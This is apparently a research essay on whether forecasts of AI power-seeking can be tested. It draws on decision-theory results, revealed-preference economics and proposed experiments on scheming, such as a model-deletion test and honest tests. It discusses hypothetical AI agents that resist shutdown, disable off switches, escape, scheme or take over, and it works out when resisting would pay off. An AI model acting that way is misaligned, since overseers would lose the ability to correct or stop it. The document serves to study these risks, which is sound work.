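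His remaining objection is that we learn little about an actual agent from permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a permutation that favours robbery, and if we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations favour some crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values were not drawn at random from the permutations. He expects the same of a superintelligent agent with imperfect training and an imperfect capacity for moral learning. The comparison depends on training shaping AI systems about as reliably as upbringing shapes people, which is in dispute and can't be settled by counting permutations.

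Defenders may answer that training will produce bad goals for reasons unrelated to permutations. Thorstad points out that an agent that values green tea slightly too highly also has faulty goals, but nobody needs to fear it. The strong version requires much larger faults, in which the agent places far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people or values something else enough to outweigh it. He grants that some agents have learned the wrong goal, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, but notes that many of these examples involve very simple systems.

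He also reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o's developers trained it to give such answers, but his point about the size of the fault doesn't depend on it.

### What follows from random goals

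The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that power-seeking isn't convergent even for agents whose goals we know nothing about. As Thorstad summarises his paper on "instrumental divergence", Gallow places three constraints on what we may assume about agents' desires and finds few convergent goals under them. Agents may well tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humanity could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Agents that tend to keep their options open also need not tend to make those options as secure as possible. Similarly, someone may move to a city because it has many employers without wanting to control any of them.

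Gallow also warns against definitions of power that make the claim trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then more of it is useful by definition. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Gallow says that this makes the claim easy to establish and, for the same reason, "uninteresting".

Tarsney tries to save what is right in the idea. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents our ignorance of its goals with a randomly generated utility function. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, and must not rule out any pattern of preferences or produce agents that are indifferent to everything. In his framework, a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

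If position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B. If A also lets the agent improve on each of B's lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose A, even if getting there carries a small risk of a bad outcome. Survival fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only the lottery that comes from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could also do nothing.

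Most choices are less simple, since nearly every option closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one random agents tend to prefer. His proof takes two kinds of power that appeal to different agents. With four outcomes, they work as follows:

- The power to veto lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each.
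- The power to promote lets an agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1. It can expect 1 from the veto and 5/6 from promotion, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It can expect 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from promotion, so it prefers promotion. A process that treats all outcomes alike may produce mostly one kind of agent or mostly the other, so we can't predict which power its agents will seek until we know more about their goals.

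Tarsney makes an exception for agents that are close to absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility, whether easy or hard to please, prefers any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it will therefore be tempted to try, unless its prospects are already good or trying would require giving up a lot. In a world of many strong agents, none of which has a realistic chance of absolute power, he thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

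Even in this exception, the prediction depends on the agent's goals. Suppose a successful takeover gives an agent its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed one gives it its worst, worth 0. If the takeover would succeed with probability p, and the agent expects a value of v from leaving people in charge, trying is worthwhile only when $p>v$. The agent's goals determine v. If v is 0.9, the agent needs a more than 90% chance of success. The exception also doesn't cover present systems, because nobody has yet observed an agent that could take nearly everything.

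Seeking power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power probably limits another's, but Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

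### Turner's later view

Turner himself now argues that instrumental convergence depends on AI psychology, his term for anything that affects how a system chooses its next action. He was answering defenders who think the danger lies in the set of possible plans. Bensinger, for example, imagined drawing plans at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping those that achieve some very difficult feat. On this view, most of the remaining plans would be dangerous whatever the AI was like.

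Turner replies that the world determines which results are possible and what an agent must give up to get them, but not which plan the agent picks. Suppose someone is in a hallway with a one-way door to a room of apples at one end and a one-way door to a room of bananas at the other. They can't get both fruits, but which one they eat depends on how they choose. Similarly, suppose the best safe plan for a task succeeds 60 percent of the time and the best dangerous plan 90 percent. The 30-point gap, which Turner calls the alignment tax, is a fact about the world, but whether an AI would accept the lower chance of success for the sake of safety depends on the AI. Treating the AI's plan as a random draw that favors short plans also assumes something about how the AI chooses.

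His own theorems fit this account, because they cover only agents that decide in certain ways. He doesn't infer that advanced AI will be safe.

One reader objected that counting can be a good explanation even when other processes are possible in principle. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you will not trap nearly all the molecules on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the molecules look like that. The explanation holds even though you could in theory build a device that tracks each molecule and opens and shuts the door at the right moments. The reader thought the same might be true of AI, though he wasn't sure. Counting works for the gas because nothing sorts the molecules, but training does sort goals, since developers reward some kinds of conduct and penalise others, so the dispute is about how well the sorting works.

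### What defenders can still say

The sceptics have shown that certain arguments for the strong version fail, not that the strong version is improbable. Tarsney makes this point about Gallow and Thorstad. An exchange among philosophers shows how far a defender can get without the strong version. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne had listed instrumental convergence among their reasons for doubting that people will align very powerful AI systems, meaning give them goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Svarc objected in *Defending Alignment* that the thesis doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. Svarc thinks the argument needs the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best strategy even if it destroys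 humanity. He finds no defence of this premise.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point but say that instrumental convergence only has to lower the odds of success. They ask three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. They think people may treat AI systems badly by constantly destroying them and replacing them with better ones, taking the products of their work and frustrating most of their goals. Under such conditions, a desire for self-preservation would more easily lead to conflict. With invented probabilities of 1/2, 2/5 and 1/5, the risk would be 4 percent.

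The four-outcome example can also support their side. Suppose again that 90 percent of the goals that training produces rank shutdown highest. If developers deploy ten systems from separate training runs, and their goals are independent, the chance that at least one of them does best by avoiding shutdown is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

And 90 percent is a generous assumption, because customers pay for agents that get work done and would have little use for one that preferred being off to everything else. Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

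This is the best reply to the sceptics, and it succeeds as a case for precaution. But making it means conceding their main point, because it replaces "capable agents will probably disempower people" with "the risk is too large to ignore". In Popper's terms, the second claim has much less content. Neither a catastrophe nor its absence would refute an estimate of 4 percent. The three probabilities that go into the estimate are easier to test, because they concern the goals AI systems have and how people treat those systems.

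### Goals, options and planning horizon

To turn the theorem into a forecast that could fail, the forecaster has to say which goals an agent has, which options it can recognise and use, and how far ahead it plans.

She can estimate the agent's goals from the training process or from separate tests, but not from the behaviour she is trying to predict, because any behaviour fits some reward function. The relevant goals are also subtler than in the four-outcome case. Few developers would train an agent to want shutdown above all else, but many would train it to accept shutdown on request. So she needs to know how the agent ranks obeying that request against finishing its work.

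A forecast about a given system has to count only the options that the system can find. Turner and colleagues describe a state from which an agent could reach three end points, although only one action in an astronomically large number leads to each of two of them. An ideal agent would value that state for all three. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two, and would do better in a state with two end points that it can find. The forecast also has to treat options that the system doesn't care to distinguish, like the states of Dreamland, as one.

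The planning horizon can reverse a prediction while everything else stays the same. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if it stops now, as instructed. If it resists, it gets nothing now and 0.2 at every later step, a total worth

$$\frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This comes to 0.2 when γ is 0.5, so the agent does better to stop, and 1.8 when γ is 0.9, so it does better to resist. The switch happens at γ = 5/6. A forecaster who doesn't specify γ, which is how much the agent cares about later steps, can explain either choice afterwards.

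Suppose the forecaster first runs separate tests of the agents' goals, abilities and planning horizon. The tests show that agents from a certain training process care more about finishing their work than about obeying, can disable an off switch when asked to, and value rewards many steps ahead almost as much as immediate ones. She predicts that most of them will disable the switch when a shutdown would interrupt their work. If 90 out of 100 leave it alone, her forecast has failed, though the theorem is still true. If the tests were sound, she can't blame the agents' goals, abilities or horizon, so she would have to give up the assumption that such agents choose whatever best serves their goals.

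## Why a goal can be found for any behaviour, and what restores testability

The charge that power-seeking forecasts rule nothing out has a formal basis, because any record of behaviour fits some goal. Economists faced the same charge against the theory that consumers maximise utility, and answered it by working out which purchases the theory rules out and what share of all possible purchases these are.

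### Goals that fit any record

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, whereas reinforcement learning trains a policy from a given reward function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving to explain the appeal. A programmer would need an exhaustive, weighted list of everything a good driver cares about, so it would be easier to infer the list by watching people drive.

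In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that an observed policy was optimal and worked out which reward functions would make it so. There are usually many, and they always include a reward that is the same in every state. For example, a driver who earns one point a minute wherever she goes does equally well whether she stops at a red light or runs it, so both policies are optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. That is a sensible way to teach a machine to drive, but we can't tell from the observed behaviour that the chosen reward is the true one, because the rejected rewards also make that behaviour optimal.

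We can exclude indifference by requiring that the agent prefer some outcomes to others, but this isn't enough. Some writers on AI risk rely on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources. Someone who would pay to swap a blue coat for a green one, the green for a grey and the grey for the blue can end up with her original coat and less money. A capable agent would avoid such losses, so we should expect it to act as if it were maximising expected utility.

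The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion excludes no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates his point that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. The woman with the coats has lost nothing if she wanted to trade coats in a circle. A reply on LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

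Both constructions assume an agent that does as well as possible by its own goals. Real agents make mistakes, and allowing for mistakes adds another unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any errors and biases. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behaviour given a suitable planner, because there is always a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

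Such a planner looks contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They find three absurd pairs among the simplest:

- a planner that always produces the observed conduct, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for any other;
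- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

These programs are short because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a person would also have to state how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of her social security number, shifts the price she will pay for something, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts are longer but don't prove it. Their argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

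Another of their results doesn't depend on how complicated people are. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner aim at the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as short. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that pursues its goal well from one that has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

An AI system that always accepts shutdown may be willing to stop, or it may aim to keep running and be very bad at it. Defenders of power-seeking forecasts often say that an obedient agent was not yet capable enough, which is a mild form of the second explanation.

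People often agree about what someone else wants or whether they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observed behaviour could supply them. Besides observing behaviour, developers of AI systems know what they rewarded in training and can examine the network itself. The theorem doesn't cover this additional evidence, but anyone who uses the evidence still has to explain how it bears on the system's goals.

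If forecasters knew what an agent would do in every situation, they could predict its conduct without knowing its goals. But they never know this. They have records of how weak agents behaved and want to predict what strong agents will do, and goals that fit the same records can lead to very different predictions about strong agents.

### Sixty-four records

An agent comes to three forks in a row and turns left or right at each. Its destination depends only on how many times it turns left. No left turns lead to a workshop, one leads to a library, two lead to a warehouse, and three lead to a room where its operators switch it off. The agent makes this trip twice. Each trip has eight possible routes, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible records of the two trips.

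Suppose the theory is that the agent has a goal, and the goal may concern the whole record. Then for each of the 64 records, some goal ranks it highest, so the theory permits all of them.

Suppose instead that the agent has the same goal on both trips, that the goal ranks the four end states without ties, and that the agent always reaches the one it ranks highest. Then both trips must end in the same place. One route leads to the workshop, three lead to the library, three to the warehouse and one to the switch-off room, so the number of permitted records is

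$$1^2+3^2+3^2+1^2=20.$$

The theory now rules out 44 records. After a single trip it can't rule out any, because each of the eight routes leads to a place the agent might rank highest. One dramatic incident therefore can't contradict the claim that the agent has a stable goal, unless someone has established beforehand what the goal is.

Without any assumption about stable goals, the forecast that the agent will avoid the switch-off room permits seven routes on each trip, and so 49 records. Adding the assumption of a single fixed goal leaves 19. The forecast forbids 15 records by itself, but a fixed goal already excludes the 14 in which only one trip ends in the switch-off room. So the forecast rules out only one more record, the one in which the agent goes to the switch-off room on both trips.

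So most of the content comes from the assumption that the agent has one goal and keeps it, and instrumental convergence adds little. A defender could quietly drop parts of this assumption. If the goal may change between trips, or if the agent may be indifferent between end states, all 64 records are possible again.

AI Impacts replied to Shah that coherence can matter by changing probabilities, even if it rules out no behaviour. In the example, suppose one hypothesis is that the agent has a fixed goal about end states, with each of the four equally likely to be its favourite, and that it picks at random among the routes to that state. The other hypothesis is that it has a goal about whole records, with all 64 equally likely to be its favourite. If both trips end in the library, the probability of that exact record is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36 on the first hypothesis and 1/64 on the second. The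 likelihood ratio is 64/36, or about 1.8, in favour of the fixed goal.

But this calculation needs probabilities for the different goals, and coherence doesn't supply them. One source is the agent's training. Developers usually reward an agent for what it achieves, so it is unlikely to have a goal such as turning left, right and then left again for its own sake. This is a reasonable assumption about training, but it could be false.

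### How economists answered the charge

Some sets of purchases can contradict an economist's claim that a shopper buys whatever gives her the most utility. Suppose a woman spends 12 crowns each day on bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs 4 crowns and a cheese 3, and she buys three loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys three cheeses. Each day she could have bought three of the other food for 9 crowns, so she seems to prefer the loaves on Monday and the cheeses on Tuesday. If she always prefers more food to less, no single set of tastes explains both purchases.

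The general rule is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought the first when she could have afforded the second, or if a chain of such choices connects them. GARP forbids buying the second basket at prices where the first would have cost strictly less. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give the theorem in a form that a computer can check. Let $p_i$ be the prices on day i and $x_i$ the basket bought. The purchases fit some utility function if and only if there are numbers $U_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that, for every pair of days,

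$$U_i\le U_j+\lambda_j\,p_j\cdot(x_i-x_j).$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of the basket bought on day i, and $\lambda_j$ is the value of an extra crown on day j. For the bread and cheese, the inequalities are $U_1\le U_2-3\lambda_2$ and $U_2\le U_1-3\lambda_1$. Adding them gives $0\le-3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

The theorem has content because economists ruled out the assumptions that would let them fit a goal to any agent. The utility function must be the same every day, so the economist can't say that the woman's tastes changed on Monday night. It must also rank more above less, which excludes a shopper who doesn't care what she buys.

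A set of purchases can still pass the test because the test is easy. The idea of comparing real shoppers with random ones goes back to Gary Becker in 1962, according to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022). In 1987 Stephen Bronars used it to measure a test's power, the probability that someone who divides her money at random will fail. In the bread and cheese example, a shopper fails if she spends more than 4/7 of her money on the more expensive food on both days. A random shopper has a 3/7 chance of doing this each day, so the power is only 9/49, or about 18 percent.

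The remaining share, 40/49 or about 0.82, is the proportion of all possible choices that the theory permits. Crawford and Tian, following the economist Reinhard Selten, call this proportion the Area, and it has the same value in their own two-good illustration. In 1991 Selten proposed scoring a theory by the proportion of cases it gets right minus its Area. A theory that permits every choice is always right, but its Area is 1, so it scores 0.

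Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, used this score to judge whether shoppers' choices that fit the theory are a success for it or a sign that "almost anything goes". They applied the score to a panel of households and concluded that it can radically change the assessment of the theory.

Crawford and Tian show that adding goods can quickly remove the empirical content. When they added a third good to their illustration, the Area rose from 0.82 to about 0.95. They proved that for any fixed number of observations, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. A contradiction requires at least one basket that leans heavily towards particular goods, and with many goods, nearly all ways of dividing the money spread it too evenly. In simulations with prices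 modelled on grocery purchases in Denver, ten observations of 24 goods gave an Area of 0.9996.

Extra assumptions restored much of the empirical content. Crawford and Tian assumed that preferences are separable, meaning roughly that the shopper's tastes within each group of goods don't depend on what she buys from other groups. Splitting the 24 goods into six groups of four reduced the Area to at most 0.07, or to 0.005 under a stricter form of the assumption. Adding observations helped less. With ten observations the Area passed 0.95 at 11 goods, and with 50 it still reached 0.95 by 20 goods.

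The theorem is about dividing budgets, so it doesn't apply directly to AI agents, but the reason for the loss of content probably does. An AI agent with a computer has far more options than a shopper, and the more ways an agent has to act, the less likely it is to contradict a loosely stated goal by accident. So we should expect the claim that an agent has stable preferences, by itself, to rule out less behaviour as the agent's options increase.

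### Scoring the forecasts

Selten's score for a single record is 1 minus the Area if the theory permits the record, and minus the Area if it doesn't. Applied to the agent that makes two trips, it gives:

| What the forecaster assumes | Records permitted | Area | Score if the record fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some goal about the whole record | 64 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Avoids the switch-off room | 49 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
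| One fixed goal about end states | 20 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| One fixed goal, and avoids the switch-off room | 19 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A goal named beforehand: the warehouse | 9 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Popper's comparison by potential falsifiers can't rank the forecast about shutdown against the fixed goal, because each rules out a record that the other allows. Selten's score can rank them, sometimes in the opposite order to their pass rates. Suppose 95 of 100 agents avoid the switch-off room on both trips, but only 60 end both trips in the same place. The forecast about shutdown scores 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18, and the fixed goal scores 0.60 − 0.31 = 0.29. If agents chose their turns by tossing a coin, each theory would score 0 on average.

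The score counts all 64 records equally, which makes sense if the rival theory is that agents act at random. But the serious rival to power-seeking forecasts is that developers can train agents to accept shutdown, which predicts the record in which the agent goes to the switch-off room twice. Forbidding that record adds only 1/64 to the score, even though it is the record that separates the two theories. The Area is therefore good at detecting empty forecasts, but it is a poor way to decide how much credit a non-empty forecast deserves.

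### Restrictions that would give the forecasts content

Economists made their theory testable by adding four kinds of restriction, and the same kinds would work for power-seeking forecasts, though some are more realistic than others for language models. The restrictions are observing behaviour repeatedly, requiring a sacrifice to seek power, naming a class of goals, and fixing the goals beforehand.

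Repeated observation is the easiest, because experimenters can start thousands of copies of a model from the same state, and no copy has any memory of the others. In the example, the share of possible records consistent with one fixed goal falls from 100 percent after one trip to 31 percent after two, 11 percent after three and 4 percent after four. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a fair test has to allow some lapses. If the forecaster allows any one of the four trips to end in a different place, the share rises from 4 to 32 percent, about the same as after two trips with no lapses allowed.

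*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people make several decisions together or one at a time, shows the same effect. Random choices would pass one of its strictest combinations of tests with probability 0.0005, or 0.014 if the researchers allow two errors. The forecaster should therefore decide before the experiment how many errors to allow. She should also vary the situation, because running the same prompt a thousand times measures only how often the model does one thing. Copies that receive different instructions may take on different roles, so she also has to find out whether they share a goal.

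If an agent plans optimally, watching it in enough different environments can narrow down its reward, apart from differences that don't affect its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if its planning may be faulty in unknown ways, no number of environments is sure to be enough.

Making power cost something is also realistic, since experimenters control the budgets of time, money or points that a model works with. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job, and there is a 35 percent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes, which would leave it with nothing. It can pay to disable the switch. If disabling the switch is free, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown may do it or not, and neither choice tells us much. If it costs c points, an agent that cares only about its points should pay when

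$$10-c>0.65\times10,$$

that is, when c is below 3.5. Offer it the choice at prices of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and there are 32 possible patterns of accepting and refusing. An agent that puts any fixed value on staying switched on accepts up to some price and refuses above it, which allows six patterns. An agent that cares only about the points has just one: it accepts at 1, 2 and 3 and refuses at 4 and 5.

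The calculation assumes that the model values the points, which the experimenter has to check separately. She could offer insurance against a crash that is equally likely to end the job. If the model buys it at 1, 2 and 3 points and refuses it at 4 and 5, it is responding to prices as expected, and she can't later attribute its behaviour with the off switch to a misunderstanding of the points.

Prices chosen to expose contradictions can make a test easier to pass than random prices do. Some economists choose each new set of prices so that the shopper can exactly afford the previous basket. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods, this design had an Area of 0.97, against 0.77 for random prices. Before running a real AI agent, an experimenter can check for the same problem by computing how often a random agent would pass.

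To name a class of goals, the forecaster only has to write down which goals she will accept as explanations, but choosing the right class for language models is difficult. Instrumental convergence is about goals for end states, such as having more money or staying switched on. But developers also train models to follow rules about conduct rather than end states, such as not deceiving the user.

Suppose the agent in the example has learned never to turn left twice in a row. Five routes follow this rule, so 25 records do, and in 14 of them the two trips end in different places. In those 14, the agent would be consistent, but the theory that it has a fixed goal about end states would fail. A forecaster can allow for this by accepting the rules that the developers say they trained for and a short list of others that she names in advance. She can't accept every rule that fits, because "do exactly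 what the agent did" always fits. This approach seems practical, because several developers publish the principles they train their models to follow.

Fixing the goal beforehand gives a forecast the most content, but it is the hardest option to apply to a language model. In the example, a forecast that names the warehouse as the agent's favourite place permits nine records, and one that names the workshop permits only one. Experimenters can write a goal into a model's instructions and derive a prediction from it. But a model that seeks power while following those instructions may not have that goal without them, and its final goal may be to do as it is told. Developers know what they rewarded during training, but a model can learn something other than what they intended.

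The remaining option is to estimate goals from one set of choices and use them to predict another, as economists do. Researchers have already run tests of this kind on language models. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had a GPT model and human subjects divide budgets in choices about risk, time, other people and food. It scored each on how consistent its choices were, minus the score that random choices would get. The averages were between 0.274 and 0.281 for the GPT model and between 0.244 and 0.266 for the people.

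The result shows that one can measure whether a language model's preferences are consistent without assuming what they are. The model tested is long out of date, and dividing budgets consistently is not evidence of wanting power. Before offering a model a way to avoid shutdown, a forecaster could use such budget choices to measure how it ranks obeying its operators against finishing its work.

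## Observations that would count against power-seeking forecasts

Several people who take power-seeking forecasts seriously have said what would change their minds or proposed tests that could. These range from a superintelligence that behaves well to an experiment a company could run on its next model.

### What holders of the forecasts have said

In a forum discussion about whether language models are agents or only imitate them, a defender of Yudkowsky's views wrote that parts of those views would be false if people built a superintelligence that could obviously take over and it didn't, "without us doing quite a lot of work to ensure that outcome". The defender wasn't sure which parts, but guessed that they would concern the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

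People could make this observation only by running the risk that the forecast warns about. Defenders of the view would also have to limit the exception, as Omohundro's proviso about counteracted drives had to be limited, by saying how much work is too much for the observation to count. Even then, they would give up some other part of the view and keep instrumental convergence. If a superintelligence left people in charge because its makers had easily given it good goals, nobody would have learned what one with bad goals does.

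A critic in the same discussion suggested earlier evidence that could count against the view. Current models make many mistakes, the critic argued, so if they reasoned as instrumental convergence describes, they would sometimes wrongly conclude that they could take over, and try. At the very least, researchers who study the models' inner workings should often find them considering a takeover and dropping the idea as unrealistic. The defender answered that current models have much less coherent preferences about the future than most people do. This is an auxiliary assumption that researchers can check with the kind of consistency tests economists use on shoppers. If models' preferences become as consistent as people's and thoughts of takeover still don't appear, defenders can no longer give this answer.

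Yudkowsky once put the threshold for reasoning about avoiding shutdown well below superintelligence. Guive's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* quotes him as writing that when an AI realises it runs on a computer and cannot act after a shutdown, "we expect the AI to by default reason" about how to prevent one. Citing this passage would have strengthened Barnett and colleagues' complaint about reinterpreted predictions. The passage commits Yudkowsky to a behaviour that people can look for in models that aren't dangerous yet, though it doesn't say that weak models will plot to take over, and "by default" leaves room for training to remove the tendency.

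Researchers who study scheming have given probabilities for their forecasts. Guive, adapting a definition by Carlsmith, calls a model a schemer if it deliberately manipulates its own training to later get power and pursue long-term goals its developers didn't want. In 2026 one researcher recalled an unpublished draft from October 2024 that put the chance of scheming at about 4 percent for an AI that could roughly triple the labour going into AI research. The researcher would probably have said 2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a less capable Anthropic model.

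Finding that a model is honest barely tests a forecast this low. Someone who put the chance of scheming at 2 percent gave that result a probability of 0.98, and a sceptic who ruled scheming out gave it 1. The researcher said the estimate depends mainly on how well a model can think through complex plans without writing its reasoning down. Companies have made some progress towards automating AI research with models that still reason largely in words, which is partly why the researcher's estimate for the period before full automation fell. The researcher also expected any scheming at this level to be clumsy two times out of three. If that is right, people have a fair chance of seeing the first cases before a catastrophe.

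Another researcher said they had lowered their estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, from about 25 percent as of 2022 to about 15 percent, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of thought that show no sign of scheming in ordinary training. In odds, this is a fall from 1/3 to 3/17, so the researcher treated the evidence as about half as probable if such AIs will scheme as if they won't. The researcher added the qualification "in ordinary training" only after a colleague objected that a version of one OpenAI model had speculated at length about how it would be rewarded, in tests that tempted it to break rules. The researcher held that the forecast had always been about scheming without such temptation. If they had settled this beforehand, both would have known what those tests could show.

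In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that they are worried about later systems and don't know when these will arrive. They think a breakthrough could in principle come tomorrow or might be a decade away. They add, fairly, that people find it harder to predict when a new technology will arrive than to predict that it will. But because their forecast has no date, uneventful years don't count against it.

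### Tests that could go either way

Guive's own proposal, which he credits to a short post by Barnett, is an experiment on a model that is about to be deleted. Developers train a model in a secure data centre and tell it that they will soon delete its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They then delete them unless the model escapes or admits to scheming in return for a later reward. In most tests, a schemer does best by behaving well and waiting for a better opportunity. A model about to be deleted will have no later opportunity, so behaving well would mean giving up its goal.

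Guive considers three reasons why a schemer might accept deletion. It might think the threat is a bluff, so he suggests a contract that would make the developers owe a third party a ruinous sum, such as 10 billion dollars, if they keep the weights. It might sacrifice itself so that developers keep building similar models with similar goals. Or it might expect later agents to reward it for having helped them. A forecaster could use any of these reasons to explain a model's acceptance after the fact. Anyone who finds them convincing should lower the probability of resistance before the experiment, and then claim less support for the forecast if the model does resist.

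Carlsmith, in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, breaks scheming into parts that researchers can study separately in present models. A schemer must understand its own situation, have goals that reach beyond the stretch of activity for which training rewards it, and try to get high reward as a way of gaining power later. Researchers could, for example, train models on shorter and longer stretches and see how far ahead the resulting goals reach. He thinks that if researchers deliberately try to produce these parts and can't, the failure will often be interesting evidence too.

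He also proposes "honest tests", which try to get a model to reveal its aims without deceiving it. One would offer a possible schemer a secure environment with ample resources and freedom to pursue whatever it wants. The model would have to believe the offer and prefer it to waiting for a chance to take over. An agent that wants the whole world might refuse any offer people could safely make, so a refusal would be hard to interpret.

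The table lists these observations, including one that S.K. named in reply to Barnett and colleagues. The rival view is that developers can train capable models to behave well without hidden goals.

| Observation that would count against the forecasts | Who names it or supplies the grounds | Capability it presupposes | Possible before a catastrophe? | Does the rival view expect it more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
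| A superintelligence could take over and doesn't, though nobody worked hard to prevent it | Defender in the forum discussion | Far above human | Only by running the risk | Yes, strongly |
| A model that knows what a shutdown would do to it never considers preventing one | Yudkowsky's older threshold | Knowledge of its own situation | Yes | Yes |
| Error-prone models never consider a takeover, even by mistake | Critic in the same discussion | About that of present models | Yes | Yes, but defenders deny that the forecast forbids it |
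| A model facing certain deletion accepts it | Guive | Able to attempt escape or to bargain | Yes | Yes, 0.9 against 0.3 |
| Researchers try to produce the parts of scheming and fail | Carlsmith | About that of present models | Yes | Somewhat |
| Long written reasoning shows no scheming in ordinary training | Researcher who went from 25 to 15 percent | Reasoning models like R1 | Yes | By about two to one |
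| Models that could triple AI research labour don't scheme | Researcher who said 4 percent | Above Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Hardly, 1 against 0.96 |
| Safety methods keep working as models grow more capable | S.K. | Rises with each generation | Up to the level reached | Yes |

### How much each observation is worth

A forecaster updates on an observation by multiplying her prior odds for the forecast over the rival view by the likelihood ratio between the two.

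Suppose the forecast gives some observation a probability of 0.9 and the rival view gives it 0.7. The ratio is about 1.3, which takes someone from 50 percent confidence in the forecast to 56 percent. If the rival view gave the observation only 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and confidence would rise to 90 percent. Ten independent observations of the weaker kind can do slightly more than this, since

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^{10}\approx 12.$$

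If an observation of the weaker kind fails to appear, the ratio is 0.1/0.3, or 1/3, and confidence falls from 50 to 25 percent. One such failure outweighs four successes. A forecaster who counts every blackmailing chatbot as a small success therefore also needs to record the times a chatbot had the same opportunity and did not use it.

Guive puts the chance that the next big increase in scale will produce schemers at 0.1. He gives an escape attempt a probability of 0.55 if the model is a schemer and 0.05 if it isn't. After an attempt, the odds of scheming are

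$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.55}{0.05}=\frac{11}{9},$$

or 55 percent. He gives acceptance of deletion probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, so after acceptance his confidence in scheming falls from 10 to just under 4 percent. On these figures the model accepts with probability 0.84. The likeliest result is thus a modest shift against the forecast, which Guive admits is "less apt to change decisions" than the jump to 55 percent.

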